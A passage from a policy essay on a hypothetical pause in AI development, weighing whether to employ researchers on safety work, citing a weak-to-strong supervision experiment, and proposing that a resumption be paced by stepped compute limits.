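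The drawback is that it would keep the skill stock high and so make a sudden resumption more likely. Some safety research also improves models directly. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, so that people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic rightly calls this an open problem in AI safety, and Kirgis and colleagues are also right to list what appears to be the same project among experiments in improving AI models.

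Refusing to hire the roughly 5,000 technical staff for safety work would slow a resumption surprisingly little. In the basic model, losing most of their skill rather than keeping most of it made a difference of about ten months of progress. Employing even 1,000 of them on safety for three years would provide 3,000 person-years of experienced labour. That seems worth more than ten months in most cases, unless the work also speeds up training methods by a large factor. An employer could reduce that risk by assigning people to testing, monitoring and security rather than new ways of training.

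Governments that wanted a gradual resumption could control its speed better by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps than by relying on researchers to lose expertise. If they doubled the limit each year, for instance, an eightfold overhang of chips would take three years to come into use. They would have to set the first limit below the size of the last runs before the halt, because better methods would let a company do more with the same computing power. Such a rule would work whether or not researchers had stayed in practice, and inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, whereas nobody has a reliable way to measure how much expertise researchers have lost.
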